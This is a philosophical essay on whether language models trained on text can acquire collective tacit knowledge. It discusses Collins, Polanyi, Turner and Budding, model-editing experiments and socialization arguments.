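# Whether Language Models Trained on Text Acquire Collective Tacit Knowledge

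## Tacit knowledge and how language models are trained

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied it since the early 1970s, mostly among physicists. He holds that its deepest form, which he calls collective tacit knowledge, belongs to social groups rather than individuals, and that people acquire it by growing up in a group or joining one. A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of human writing, and it does not grow up in a social group. Whether it can still acquire a group's unstated knowledge is partly a philosophical question about what would count as acquiring it, and partly an empirical question about how models perform when researchers test them.

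The usual starting point is a remark by Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy: "we can know more than we can tell." It opens his book *The Tacit Dimension*, where his first example is that most people can pick out a face they know among a thousand but cannot explain how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, points out that Polanyi left open what sort of impossibility he had in mind. He may have meant that nobody can tell all of what they know at once, or that some of it can never be told. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, similarly complains that the whole discussion of the subject confuses knowledge that people have not stated with knowledge that they cannot state. He instead sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to which of three obstacles stops people from stating it.

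### What stops people from stating what they know

Polanyi's other famous example is riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how, but Polanyi worked out a rule for it. A rider who starts to tip has to steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. Nobody rides by calculating this, because they would fall before they finished. Collins remarks that a robot with much faster reactions might manage it. He calls this kind of knowledge somatic tacit knowledge. People can state it in principle, but the build and speed of human bodies and brains prevent them from using the statement to ride.

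*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions why a robot somewhere else should make a cyclist's own knowledge any less tacit, and concludes that Collins is classifying tasks rather than what anybody knows. That seems a fair complaint about the philosophy, but a classification of tasks is useful for a question about machines because it identifies what someone would have to supply before something without a human body could do the job. Whether a machine that did the job would know anything is a separate question.

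Some knowledge goes unstated for more ordinary reasons. A novice cyclist does better looking well ahead than down at the ground. This is easy to put into words, but a teacher who has done it for thirty years may not think to mention it. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, because whether it gets stated depends on the relationship between the people involved. One side may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other needs to hear. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, Collins says such knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason".

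Collins's best-known case is the TEA (Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure CO2) laser, then a new kind of gas laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Electric discharges through gas at ordinary pressure tend to collapse into arcs, so the laser uses pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it in 1970, and a considerable literature soon followed. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken in someone who had worked at one. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed and they had to go back.

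Secrecy explains some of this. One scientist told Collins that he gave his visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But nobody could have told the visitors much of what mattered, because the laboratories with working lasers did not understand it either. The best example is a wire known as the top lead. A long wire has more inductance than a short one, so it opposes sudden changes in current more strongly, and this laser depends on a sudden current. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes a later passage in which Collins says that builders in the early days did not necessarily know that the lead's inductance was important. Those who copied an existing design copied its short lead along with everything else, and got a laser that worked. A circuit diagram would not have helped them, because it shows which parts connect but not how long the wires between them are.

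The opposite mistake also happened. One source laboratory passed on equations for the electrode shape and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that took this seriously could not overcome the difficulties. But another British group had filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both got working lasers.

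*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) examines a delicate measurement that Glasgow physicists could not repeat until a colleague from Moscow worked alongside them. Collins uses "mismatched salience" for cases where the expert does not realize what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask. He uses "unrecognized knowledge" for cases where a habit passes from one to the other without either noticing that anything important has passed. The short lead seems to be unrecognized knowledge. Once someone notices such a habit, they can write it down. The Moscow visitor's shorter pumping time, for example, is now in print. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of its apparatus for about two and a half hours before each run. The visitor took half as long, which left a poorer vacuum but allowed more trials.

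One objection to the laser story is that if no one knew the length of the lead mattered, it is hard to see whose knowledge it was. The builders succeeded by copying a working design, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether copying a successful pattern amounts to knowing anything. The same doubt arises about language models, which developers train to reproduce patterns.

The robot that balances by Polanyi's formula would stay upright in city traffic, but it would not know how to ride there. Collins describes what is missing in a passage from his 2010 book, reproduced in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*. A cyclist at a busy junction has to make eye contact with drivers in a way that secures a safe passage without provoking them. How to do this differs between Amsterdam, London, Rome and Delhi, and between a ride to work and a race. The knowledge of what drivers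 in a city expect belongs to the people who use its roads, and it changes as their habits change. An individual cyclist draws on it by being one of them. This is collective tacit knowledge, which Collins thinks is far harder to put into words than the other two kinds.

Collins is not consistent about how strongly he claims that collective tacit knowledge can't be made explicit. In a magazine article quoted in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, he describes the conventions of traffic as "unknowable to any entity but humans". In his reply to the reviewers, he says more carefully that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and that some genius may explain the social tomorrow. The careful version is better to argue about because evidence could count against it. Even this version has critics. Taber (2013), a specialist in science education, replies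 in the review *Personal or Collective Knowledge* that if people can detect the cues that show what is appropriate in a setting, someone could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. Others, as in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, doubt that the knowledge is collective in the first place.

Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person learning them. This makes evidence about machines hard to interpret. A model may do well at a task that seems to require collective knowledge because most of the knowledge involved is relational and someone has written it down.

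### Why a list of rules runs out

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish two kinds of action. A person can reproduce a mimeomorphic action by repeating the same physical movement, while a polimorphic action (their spelling) needs different movements in different social settings. The standard examples, which *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) uses again, are the salute and the greeting. A soldier who makes the same arm movement has saluted again. Someone who gives a friend, a judge and a grieving neighbour the same cheerful wave has not greeted all three, and the neighbour may take the wave as a joke, hostility or a sign of madness. In cycling, turning the pedals is close to the salute, and thanking a driver who gave way is close to the greeting. The 2010 book concludes that polimorphic actions are the only ones that no one will be able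 to make explicit in the foreseeable future.

Collins argues that no set of written rules for greeting could cover every case. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a rule does not contain the rules for its own application. Collins's example is "do not walk too close to others in the street". To follow it, a person has to know what "too close" means, how that varies with the circumstances, and how to recognize those circumstances. Each further rule raises the same sort of question. If the new rule is "leave more room at night", the walker has to know whether dusk counts as night and whether the rule holds outside a crowded theatre. People follow rules like these every day, though nobody has an exhaustive list of them, so Collins infers that they must be relying on knowledge they have not stated.

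Collins had made a similar argument about algebra in the laser study. Pupils who learn to use the symbol x know without being told that an x in chalk means the same as an x in print, that the day of the week makes no difference, and that a capital X sometimes does. Collins argued that a written list of all this would grow more and more confusing until it resembled a list of every past use of x, which would be no guide to using x in the future.

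The regress argument establishes fairly firmly that explicit rules cannot cover every case. It does not show what guides judgment in the cases they leave out. Collins believes that only socialization, taking part in the life and talk of a group, can supply this guidance, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train language models on text rather than writing lists of rules for conversation. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous corpus of web pages, books, forum threads, computer code and other text. At each position, a program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability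 the model gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to more text.

Suppose the corpus includes a cyclist's blog with the sentence "The van driver looked straight at me and nodded, so I went." A model that gives "went" a higher probability than "stopped" does better on this sentence, and it will do better on many others if its parameters somehow capture what a driver's nod tends to mean. In the standard procedure, no label marks the sentence as evidence of a norm, and no cyclist corrects the model's predictions about nods. The corpus also contains many norms that are stated explicitly, for example in highway codes and in complaints about tourists on hired bikes, but training treats these passages the same as any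 other text, including stories in which everybody ignores the norms. The penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the next token, so a badly predicted word in a rule of courtesy adds no more to the penalty than an equally badly predicted word in a football report.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. In post-training, developers teach it to do so by training it further on demonstrations of good answers. They also collect ratings of its answers, from people or other models, and adjust it towards the answers that score well. Some write down principles and have a model grade answers against them. Where a program can check the result, as when code has to pass tests, developers can reward success directly. Post-training can include explicitly stated norms, such as a principle against insulting the user.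 Most ratings are less explicit, because a rater may record a preference for one reply over another without giving a reason, or without having one to give. No set of principles or ratings covers more than a small part of what people in different groups expect of each other, so if a model has any grasp of how cyclists and drivers deal with each other in Delhi, it probably got most of it in pretraining.

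In 1974, Collins imagined a list of past uses with no instructions for the next one, and he thought it would be useless as a guide. A pretraining corpus is about as close as anyone has come to such a list. Pretraining is a bet that the right procedure can produce a guide to new cases from a large enough record. The question is whether a model that has learned from a group's writing, but has never lived among its members, can judge as a competent member would in situations that no text describes. These include situations where members apply a standard they have never stated and could not state if asked.

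## What it would mean for a model to have collective tacit knowledge

Suppose a man who was always late has died, and the hearse reaches the church twenty minutes late. His daughter begins her eulogy by saying that this is early for him, and people laugh. If the undertaker had made the same joke, the family might have complained to his firm. Even the daughter's joke would have gone badly if her father had died waiting for an ambulance. People who go to funerals in that town can judge cases like these quickly, including cases they have never come across, but few of them could write down how they do it.

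The claim that a language model has acquired this ability could mean at least three things. On a performance reading, the model's judgments pass for a member's, so people from the town cannot tell its verdicts on funeral jokes from a neighbour's. On a structural reading, the model has inner states that cause and explain its judgments. For example, one state might track how close the speaker was to the dead man and influence the model's answer in every funeral case. On a membership reading, the model takes part in the group. It has to answer to the other members when it misjudges a joke, and its judgments can help change what they will laugh at.

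A system could satisfy one of these readings and fail another. Imagine a program that stores fifty thousand verdicts from townspeople and looks up the answer to each question. Anyone who asked only the stored questions would take it for a neighbour, but it has no state that tracks closeness. Its entries are separate, so if a programmer reversed the verdict on the daughter's joke, the verdict on the same joke from a son would stay the same. Conversely, a language model might have a state that tracks closeness, but its developers might have trained it to answer any question about bereavement by suggesting a talk with the family. The townspeople could tell at once that it wasn't a neighbour, because a neighbour would just say yes or no.

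Unlike either system, the dead man's new son-in-law belongs to the town, though he might do worse than both on the test. When he laughs in the wrong place at the funeral, an aunt gives him a look, and he is more careful at the next one.

Collins has used more than one of these standards. In his reply to the reviewers of the 2010 book, he says that if he can ride a bike, he knows how to ride one, whether or not he knows how he does it. By that standard, a machine that made a member's judgments would know what a member knows. But in the same reply he says that nobody should speak of animals and machines as having knowledge, even though they can do things, because they do not share our social and intentional life. This second standard requires membership, which a model could not gain by scoring well on a test.

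*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes a further condition from Collins's 2010 book, that something can have tacit knowledge only if it also has explicit knowledge. Collins says that cats, dogs, sieves and trees have no tacit knowledge because they have no explicit knowledge to contrast it with. A language model can produce a page on funeral etiquette on request, so it is not obviously in the same position as a sieve. But Collins also holds that text has no meaning until someone interprets it, so he could deny that producing the page shows any knowledge.

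If models performed well, that would therefore be evidence against a prediction that they must fail, but Collins could still say that they know nothing. He would also deny that good performance shows much about how they work. In the *Introduction* to *Understanding the Tacit*, Turner (2014) reads Collins as holding that when one thing can do another's job, this implies nothing about whether the two have similar internal causes.

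### Looking for causes inside the model

Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) defends a version of the structural reading. Budding takes her definition of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 was looking for a middle case between two ways a system can follow a rule. In the first, the system retrieves the rule from a database, as in the expert systems that programmers built by writing down what specialists told them. In the second, the system's behaviour merely matches the rule.

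Matching a rule is not enough for tacit knowledge of it, because the same behavior can fit several rules. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs might fit the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. Quine asked what makes one set of rules the set that guides their speech if several sets fit everything they say. Davies answers that it depends on the system's internal causal structure. He sets three conditions, which Budding illustrates with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

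A system can be described semantically only if its inputs and outputs represent something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the names of cities do so in the ordinary way, and Budding thinks language models easily meet this condition.

The main condition, causal systematicity, requires that inputs sharing a pattern of meaning lead to their outputs through a shared cause. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" should both lead to "Paris" through the same component, which Davies calls a causal common factor. Sentences about the Brandenburg Gate should go through a different one. A network that had memorized each sentence separately would give the same answers by separate routes, like the program with fifty thousand verdicts. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by altering the component that produces one answer about the Eiffel Tower and checking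 whether all the other answers about it change too, as they would if the component were a common factor.

Syntactic structure here requires inputs with the same kind of meaning to share a property inside the network, such as a pattern of activity, that causes them all to engage the common factor. The term does not refer to grammar.

Davies denied that typical neural networks meet the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with the context. The pattern for "coffee" is slightly different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that all inputs about coffee share. Without such a property, nothing ensures that these inputs engage the same cause, so the networks lack causal systematicity too.

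Budding replies that the condition is stricter than necessary. A language model first turns each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives the word's position in a space with many dimensions. Words that people use in similar contexts end up near each other. She argues that it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to be close together, since the network can then process them in the same way.

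This is reasonable up to a point, but it changes what the condition does. In Davies's account, the shared property was supposed to ensure that similar inputs engage the same cause. Closeness does not ensure this, because a network could still treat two neighbouring points differently. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether it does, so Budding's case rests mostly on the experiments.

The main study is by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), and Budding analyses it in detail. They first disrupted a model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer to a factual prompt. They then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They altered the weights in one of those modules so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model behaved in ways that a network of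 memorized sentences would not. It also gave the new location when they reworded the prompt, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. After a similar edit moved the tower to Berlin, the model produced text in which a visitor walking to it passes the Brandenburg Gate.

Budding rightly calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to rewordings and some changed unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units are involved in many processes. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places the tracing had identified. The tracing may therefore not show where a fact is stored, or the fact may be spread over several layers. The results also come from early models such as GPT-J. Budding only assumes that later models have tacit knowledge too, but considers the assumption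 reasonable.

Budding uses "tacit knowledge" in a different sense from Collins. Her example is the location of the Eiffel Tower, an explicit fact found in guidebooks. She calls a model's knowledge of it tacit because nobody can read it off the model's weights without a lot of work. Davies's conditions describe the inside of a single system and do not mention groups, so someone who belongs to no group could meet them. Budding also sets aside the question of whether such states amount to knowledge in any stronger sense. If Meng and colleagues are right about the Eiffel Tower, a model trained on text can have organized inner causes, but it does not follow that the model has learned anything a group knows and cannot say.

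Budding describes a possibility closer to what Collins has in mind, in which a structure guides a model's behaviour even though no description could, even in principle, fit what it represents. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) claims that nothing valuable in these models can be captured in readable rules, and cites the worse performance of expert systems as evidence. But that performance shows only that the rules people managed to write were not good enough. Davies's conditions do not settle the question, since a common factor can guide behaviour whether or not anyone can describe it.

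In principle, a researcher could run the same kind of experiment on funerals. They would look for a state in the model that tracks closeness to the dead man, alter it so that the undertaker counts as a son, and check which verdicts change. The verdict on the undertaker's joke should change, and verdicts on whether he may sit in the front pew or cry during the service probably should too, but verdicts about parking should not.

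The difficulty is deciding which funeral cases belong together. Meng and colleagues could say in advance which answers an edit should change, because everyone agrees which sentences are about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The right grouping of funeral cases is much less obvious, and knowing it is a large part of what the townspeople know but cannot say. The researcher would need them to sort the cases before the experiment could show anything about their knowledge.

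### Whether there is anything collective to acquire

The discussion so far has assumed that the townspeople share a body of knowledge. Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, thinks this assumption is mistaken. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, he says that Collins argues for collective facts from evidence that is only about social interaction. The evidence shows people learning from each other, correcting each other and getting along. In Turner's view, it does not show that they all draw on a separate body of knowledge belonging to the group.

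Turner gives the fuller version of the argument in *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013), which looks back at his 1994 book and challenges theories of shared practices in general. It begins with the familiar reasoning that people must share a framework because they communicate and could not do so without one. Turner points out that this resembles the argument that rules run out, as with the rule against walking too close to others. He accepts that people need something tacit, but it does not follow that they all need the same thing, since two walkers who both keep a polite distance may be relying on different things.

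Turner then asks how the same tacit content could get into many heads. Explicit teaching often fails, so if people shared a complicated framework that nobody had ever stated, they would need a far more reliable way of passing it on, and nobody has found one. He considers mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a person makes a movement and when they watch someone else make it. These might explain how people imitate without practice, but they respond only to what is visible and do not copy it exactly. Millions of people, for example, have watched Tiger Woods swing a golf club without acquiring his swing.

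On this account, people form habits through feedback, by trying things, some of which work. Feedback can make their behavior look alike without making them alike inside. Everyday experience probably produces more variety than formal training because nobody is controlling the feedback. Turner thinks rituals produce a uniformity of habits that is real but superficial. The mourners in the church stand and sit together, and may laugh together at the daughter's joke, one because it sounds like her father and another because the last eulogy was unbearable. They don't need to share a rule about jokes for the funeral to go well.

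Turner sets a very high standard for sharing, on which people really share something only if they have acquired it without error. By that standard, no two people share a language, since no two have quite the same vocabulary or accent. A defender of Collins could reply that close similarity is enough. But then it is hard to see what the collective adds, because similar habits are roughly what Turner already proposed.

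If Turner is right, a model only needs to develop habits that fit with those of the townspeople, as each of them did, because there is no collective store of knowledge for it to reach. Its inner workings can differ from theirs, since theirs differ from each other's. A structural reading can still require states that explain the model's judgments, but it should not require the same states a member has, because on Turner's view there is no standard member to compare the model with.

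This removes one obstacle, but Turner's townspeople got their habits partly from the looks on other people's faces, while a model in pretraining gets a penalty for predicting the wrong word. His argument doesn't show that habits trained by such a penalty will fit. He does discuss a case in which people seem to have learned from a recording. According to the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, French women began to walk like Americans after American films reached Paris following the First World War. Most of them had presumably never been to America, but they could already walk and had spent their lives learning how people respond to the way a woman moves, so they had much less to learn from the films than a model has to learn from a corpus.

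In his reply to other critics, who had reviewed his 2010 book, Collins defends the collective by comparing the idea of the social to Newton's gravity. Nobody can see or touch gravity, and Newton could not say what it was, but it had consequences. Collins likewise uses the social to explain other things without explaining the social itself, and he thinks sociologists should do the same. The comparison is a fair defence against the charge that the collective is mysterious. It is less convincing as evidence for the collective, because Newton's gravity predicted the orbits of planets in detail and no rival predicted them as well, whereas Turner's rival account explains much of the same behaviour as Collins's.

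*Knowledge and what it says on the tin* (Collins 2016), a later reply, compares societies to tins of paint. A person dipped in one tin comes out an English speaker, and a person dipped in another comes out a cricketer or a gravitational wave physicist. The tins come in all sizes, some inside others, and most people have been in several. Collins says that only humans know things. Societies contain knowledge without knowing anything themselves, just as a tin of red paint need not be a red tin. This answers anyone who suspects him of believing in group minds. In the earlier reply, he had conceded that there was "something not quite squared-away" in treating knowledge as stuff while saying that only humans are knowers.

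Collins's grandchildren in England are learning English without meaning to, but if they want fluent French, they should live among French people for a while. An Italian family that opens a restaurant abroad cooks well for a generation at most, he says, and then the skill fades. Turner could accept both examples. A cook whose customers are no longer Italian gets different complaints from the ones her mother got, so her habits drift. Both accounts predict that good cooking depends on continuing contact with people who know what the food should taste like.

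Turner seems to have the stronger position on what exists, since Collins has not given a case that private habits and steady feedback could not explain. But this matters less for machines than it might appear, because both accounts still have to address whether a machine can get from text what people get from living together. In Collins's metaphor, the paint shows its colour only on humans, so a machine would stay plain however long it sat in the tin. The metaphor assumes this limit, and Collins needs a separate argument to show that machines cannot learn from text what people learn from living together. Turner faces the same question because he has to explain how people come to have habits that fit.

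### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most of the evidence about models bears on the performance reading. If a model's ratings of a hundred funeral jokes track the townspeople's average, it has learned something about their standards. But it might not pass for one of them, because individual townspeople often disagree with the average, and a model that never did might stand out. A blind test such as the Imitation Game, in which a member of a group questions a hidden member and a hidden pretender, comes closer to measuring collective tacit knowledge in the performance sense.

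Tests that alter a case also provide evidence about performance, and some indirect evidence about structure. If a researcher swaps the daughter for the undertaker in joke after joke, and the model's verdict changes each time as the townspeople's verdicts do, a list of memorized answers is an unlikely explanation. Several different inner rules could still produce the same pattern, and researchers have to intervene inside the model to tell them apart. Interventions provide direct evidence about the structural reading, but they cannot show that the model's judgments are good, because a tidy internal cause can produce bad verdicts. A model's explanation of its verdict is weaker evidence than either, because it is more text and may not describe what produced the verdict.

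None of these tests addresses the membership reading. Testing it would require watching a model in use among the same people over a long period, to see whether they hold it to their standards when it gets something wrong, whether the correction lasts, and whether the group treats its objections as coming from one of its own. Finding that people had begun to talk or joke the way the model does would not be enough, because American films changed how women walked in Paris without being members of any group there.

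## Collins's argument that text cannot replace socialization

Collins has criticized artificial intelligence in three books and various articles, always arguing that human intelligence belongs to societies and that machines do not take part in them. The machines have changed a great deal since the first book, and he now cites different failures as evidence.

### From expert systems to language models

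In *Artificial experts*, Collins (1990) argued that expert systems are limited because nobody can reproduce in symbols what every community knows. He also wrote, in a passage Richard Ennals quotes in a review of the book, that any intelligent machine seems to contradict a basic premise of Collins's own field, the study of knowledge, since a machine "is not a community or a member of society".

Collins and colleagues at the University of Bath had built an expert system to teach people to grow semiconductor crystals, and he thought such systems had some use. In another passage in Ennals's review, he says that being unable to spell out knowledge causes insoluble problems only when the users are not experts. Presumably only an experienced crystal grower can fill in what the rules leave out.

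Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, retells an example from the 1990 book. He is 69 inches tall and wants his height in centimetres. A calculator multiplies by 2.54 and gives 175.26. Nobody's height is that exact, since it changes with breathing and hair, so he reads the answer as 175. He calls this "repair". People correct a machine's output to suit the occasion without noticing, and conclude that the machine is better at arithmetic than they are.

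Deep learning made the complaint about rules obsolete, because neural networks find patterns in data without anyone writing the rules down. In *Artifictional intelligence*, Collins (2018) therefore objected instead that machines are not embedded in society. He explained this in an interview with BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, using the inventor Ray Kurzweil's description of the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognizers. Collins accepts this description for the sake of argument but adds a top layer, made up of the brains of everyone else in a person's social groups. People can recognize a cricket bat because they live in a society that has cricket bats.

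The book's evidence came largely from translation. In his review *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) describes how Collins tested Google Translate with "I field at short leg", a cricketer's way of saying where he stands. The sentence came back intact after translation into Hindi or Afrikaans and back, but through French it became "I plant with short leg". Baum thought Collins was probably right that deep learning could not master language, but he doubted that a machine would have to join society to do so. Most of the specialists he had surveyed about a decade earlier thought that an advanced AI could probably manage with a text or voice interface and no body.

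Another of Collins's tests was to translate "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small" into French. The translator has to choose a gender for "it", which should be feminine, for the suitcase. Google Translate chose the masculine, for the trophy. Collins said that deep learning did not know "the social world of trophies and suitcases". But this seems a poor test of social knowledge, because large things do not fit into small ones in any society.

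This test was also soon out of date. By 2020 the computer scientist Ernest Davis had told Collins that machines could handle about 90 percent of such sentences. Collins replied that this made no difference, because there were many similar problems that machines could not handle. In the same article he sorts AI into six levels and puts the machines of the time at the top of the second. A machine would reach the third when it could repair people's broken speech as well as people repair its output. To show this ability, he says, the game-playing program AlphaZero would have to make small talk about the coronavirus before its first move. Chatbots can now make such small talk, but Collins's full standard is a demanding Turing test, in which skilled judges hold a long conversation and try to tell a machine from a person.

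Collins knows that he can appear to be moving the goalposts. He says that something has gone wrong if critics keep doing this, but he blames AI enthusiasts for not being the first to point out what their machines still cannot do. His basic demand, that a machine should belong to a society, has stayed the same. But several of the failures he took as signs that machines lacked this membership have gone away, even though nobody has brought a machine up in a society.

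Collins argues that the newer machines succeed because they have come closer to being socialized. When people complained that deep learning had picked up racism and sexism from the internet, he called this a triumph because it showed "a capacity for socialisation". In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024), he says that language models come nearer to reproducing socialization than any earlier AI, but that they get it "from the internet not human societies".

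### Groups within groups

Collins's 2024 argument rests on his fractal model of society. A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole, and he compares society to a cauliflower, whose florets are made of smaller florets. Gravitational wave physicists are a group within physics, which is part of science, which is part of society. At every level, people enter a group through socialization, and an Imitation Game can test whether they have succeeded. At the top level are abilities that nearly everyone in the society has, such as speaking the native language, knowing what counts as dirty, and telling truth from lies.

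Unlike a floret, a person can be in many groups at once, for example as a plumber, a parent and a Christian. Collins describes a person as a molecule whose atoms are groups. Not every set of similar people counts as a group for him. People with brown hair do not, because there is nothing tacit to learn to become one of them. A blond man answering questions in writing could pass as brown-haired by lying, but he would find it much harder to pass as a plumber if a plumber asked the questions.

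Collins divides socialization into three stages, and says that the division is somewhat arbitrary.

| Stage | Where it happens | What people acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The family home or local tribe | Spoken native language, moral concepts |
| Secondary | Primary school, then high school | Written language, early technical concepts |
| Tertiary | Higher education or apprenticeship | Specialist language and skills |

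A language model learns from writing, so on this scheme it starts most of the way through the secondary stage. Collins's argument depends on what the model misses by starting there. He suggests that parents teach more than words when they name things for a baby. If they called the same object a rattle one day and a dog the next, and said it was sometimes blue and sometimes red, the child would never learn to name anything and might never learn that there is a stable world. Consistent naming also gives the child a first idea of truth, because the object really is a rattle. Collins acknowledges that this is speculation.

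Collins has better evidence about research science, which he has studied for decades, and he thinks it works in much the same way. New ideas come from small groups of scientists who meet face to face, trust each other to report honestly what they saw, and are careful about whom they admit. Families and research groups both shield newcomers from most outside opinions while they learn what to believe.

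The argument then runs as follows:

1. People draw most of their competence from the groups they belong to.
2. They acquire it in stages. The first takes place in a small, trusting circle with a restricted range of views, and it teaches a child that the world is stable and that some things are true.
3. A language model misses that stage. Its corpus starts partway through the secondary stage and mixes mainstream groups with outlying ones, without their social standing.
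4. So a model can become fluent, but it cannot get from its corpus a sense of what is true or proper.

Collins's least controversial premise is that people draw their competence from groups. Even Turner, who denies that groups have a store of knowledge, agrees that people form their habits by dealing with each other. On either view, the premise does not rule out acquiring that competence by reading what a group has written. Collins needs his other premises to show why reading would fail.

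### A newborn that can read

Collins uses a thought experiment to argue that a lack of socialization would leave even a conscious reader without a stable world. He is answering the simpler explanation many people would give, that a model has no sense of truth because it is a statistical engine that understands nothing, which would make its upbringing irrelevant. He imagines a human baby miraculously born able to read, whose only introduction to the world is the whole internet. Like the model, the baby has had no primary socialization and has no guidance about what to read. Collins says that it too would form no stable world, and because the baby is conscious, a lack of consciousness could not explain the failure.

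If Collins is right about the baby, consciousness alone is not enough to give a reader a stable world. But the baby is hypothetical, and the only reason to expect it to fail is the claim that a child needs a restricted circle first. Someone who doubts that claim can just as easily imagine the baby noticing that some websites contradict themselves and others don't. The thought experiment serves its purpose of separating the argument from the debate about consciousness, but it adds no evidence.

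Collins's example of a baby miraculously able to read also has a problem. He says that "learning language is learning to tell the truth", because a child learns both when its parents name things consistently. If the baby understands what it reads, it already knows that "rattle" means rattles and not dogs, so on his account it should already have the first idea of truth that the family is supposed to provide. If it can only turn letters into sounds, it is not really reading, and its failure would be unsurprising.

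### Whether text shows a group's standing

Collins says that on the internet, the values that hold a society together and the values of outliers "all look the same". He allows that statistics might separate them, but sees no guarantee that the statistics would match the values' standing in society. A family with very odd views gets little support from its neighbours, but people with odd views can find followers online and even get rich, and they are often the most active writers there.

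The probability a model gives to a word depends on the text before it, so its predictions can differ between groups of writers. Collins's description of a model as calculating probabilities from all the opinions it finds suggests instead that it pools them. Suppose that one in ten web pages about vaccines and autism comes from campaigners who call the link "real", and that the other nine call it "false". If a model's predictions did not depend on who was writing, its best probabilities would be 0.1 for "real" and 0.9 for "false", and its average penalty on that word would be −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9), or about 0.33. If the earlier text on the page showed whether the writer was a campaigner, a model that used it could bring the penalty close to zero. Because pretraining adjusts models to reduce this penalty, it pushes them to distinguish between groups.

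Training language models to predict text does not push them to favor one group's claims over another's. A model that predicted text perfectly would continue a campaigner's page as a campaigner would. To learn how the rest of society regards the campaigners, it has to rely on what people write about each other, such as citations, rebuttals, retraction notices, or a weary tone. These signs of standing are common, but a reader has to know whose to trust, because fringe scientists also cite each other and criticize the mainstream as harshly as it criticizes them.

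One of Collins's own examples suggests that marks such as citation counts can help filter out junk. He has about 250 publications, but Google Scholar lists 503 under his name, which he offers as an example of the junk found online. He adds that about 40 of the extra items have one citation and the rest have none. A program that dropped everything with fewer than two citations would remove all the extra items.

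It would probably also drop some of his real papers. Collins and Thorne point out that most scientific papers get hardly any citations from other scientists. When a field refutes a bad paper, it leaves a record, but a bad paper that it ignores looks much like a sound paper that nobody found interesting. The strongest version of Collins's point seems to be that text often shows who disagrees with whom but shows much less about what a group ignores.

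In the same paper, Collins and Thorne grant that a model might by chance acquire something like the scientists' criteria from text alone. In 2025 they asked nearly twenty models whether vaccines cause autism, and all gave answers that matched the medical consensus. They attribute this to agreement in the writing that the models draw on, and mention in passing that developers' corrections may have played a part. The question is also an easy one, because the retraction of the original study and the disgrace of its author are widely documented. Still, if mainstream and outlying views looked the same in text, a model would have no way to get even this question right without correction.

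### Whether a learner needs a small circle

Collins argues that a narrower upbringing is better because a child surrounded by every possible opinion would have nothing stable to learn. He admits that this goes against common sense. But he also says that reading everything works "brilliantly" for learning English, because nearly everyone who writes online is fluent. The same reasoning applies to rattles and dogs, since nearly everyone who writes about them agrees about which is which. A model that reads everything should therefore get a stable picture of ordinary things and have trouble only where writers disagree.

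The step from stable names to a moral compass is harder still. Collins distinguishes truth about the observable world from what he calls moral truth, the determination to be honest with the other members of one's group. A child who has learned what a vase is can still lie about who broke it, and needs that knowledge to tell the lie. So even if consistent naming is the first step towards honesty, as he suggests, much more is needed, and he does not show that the rest requires a small circle.

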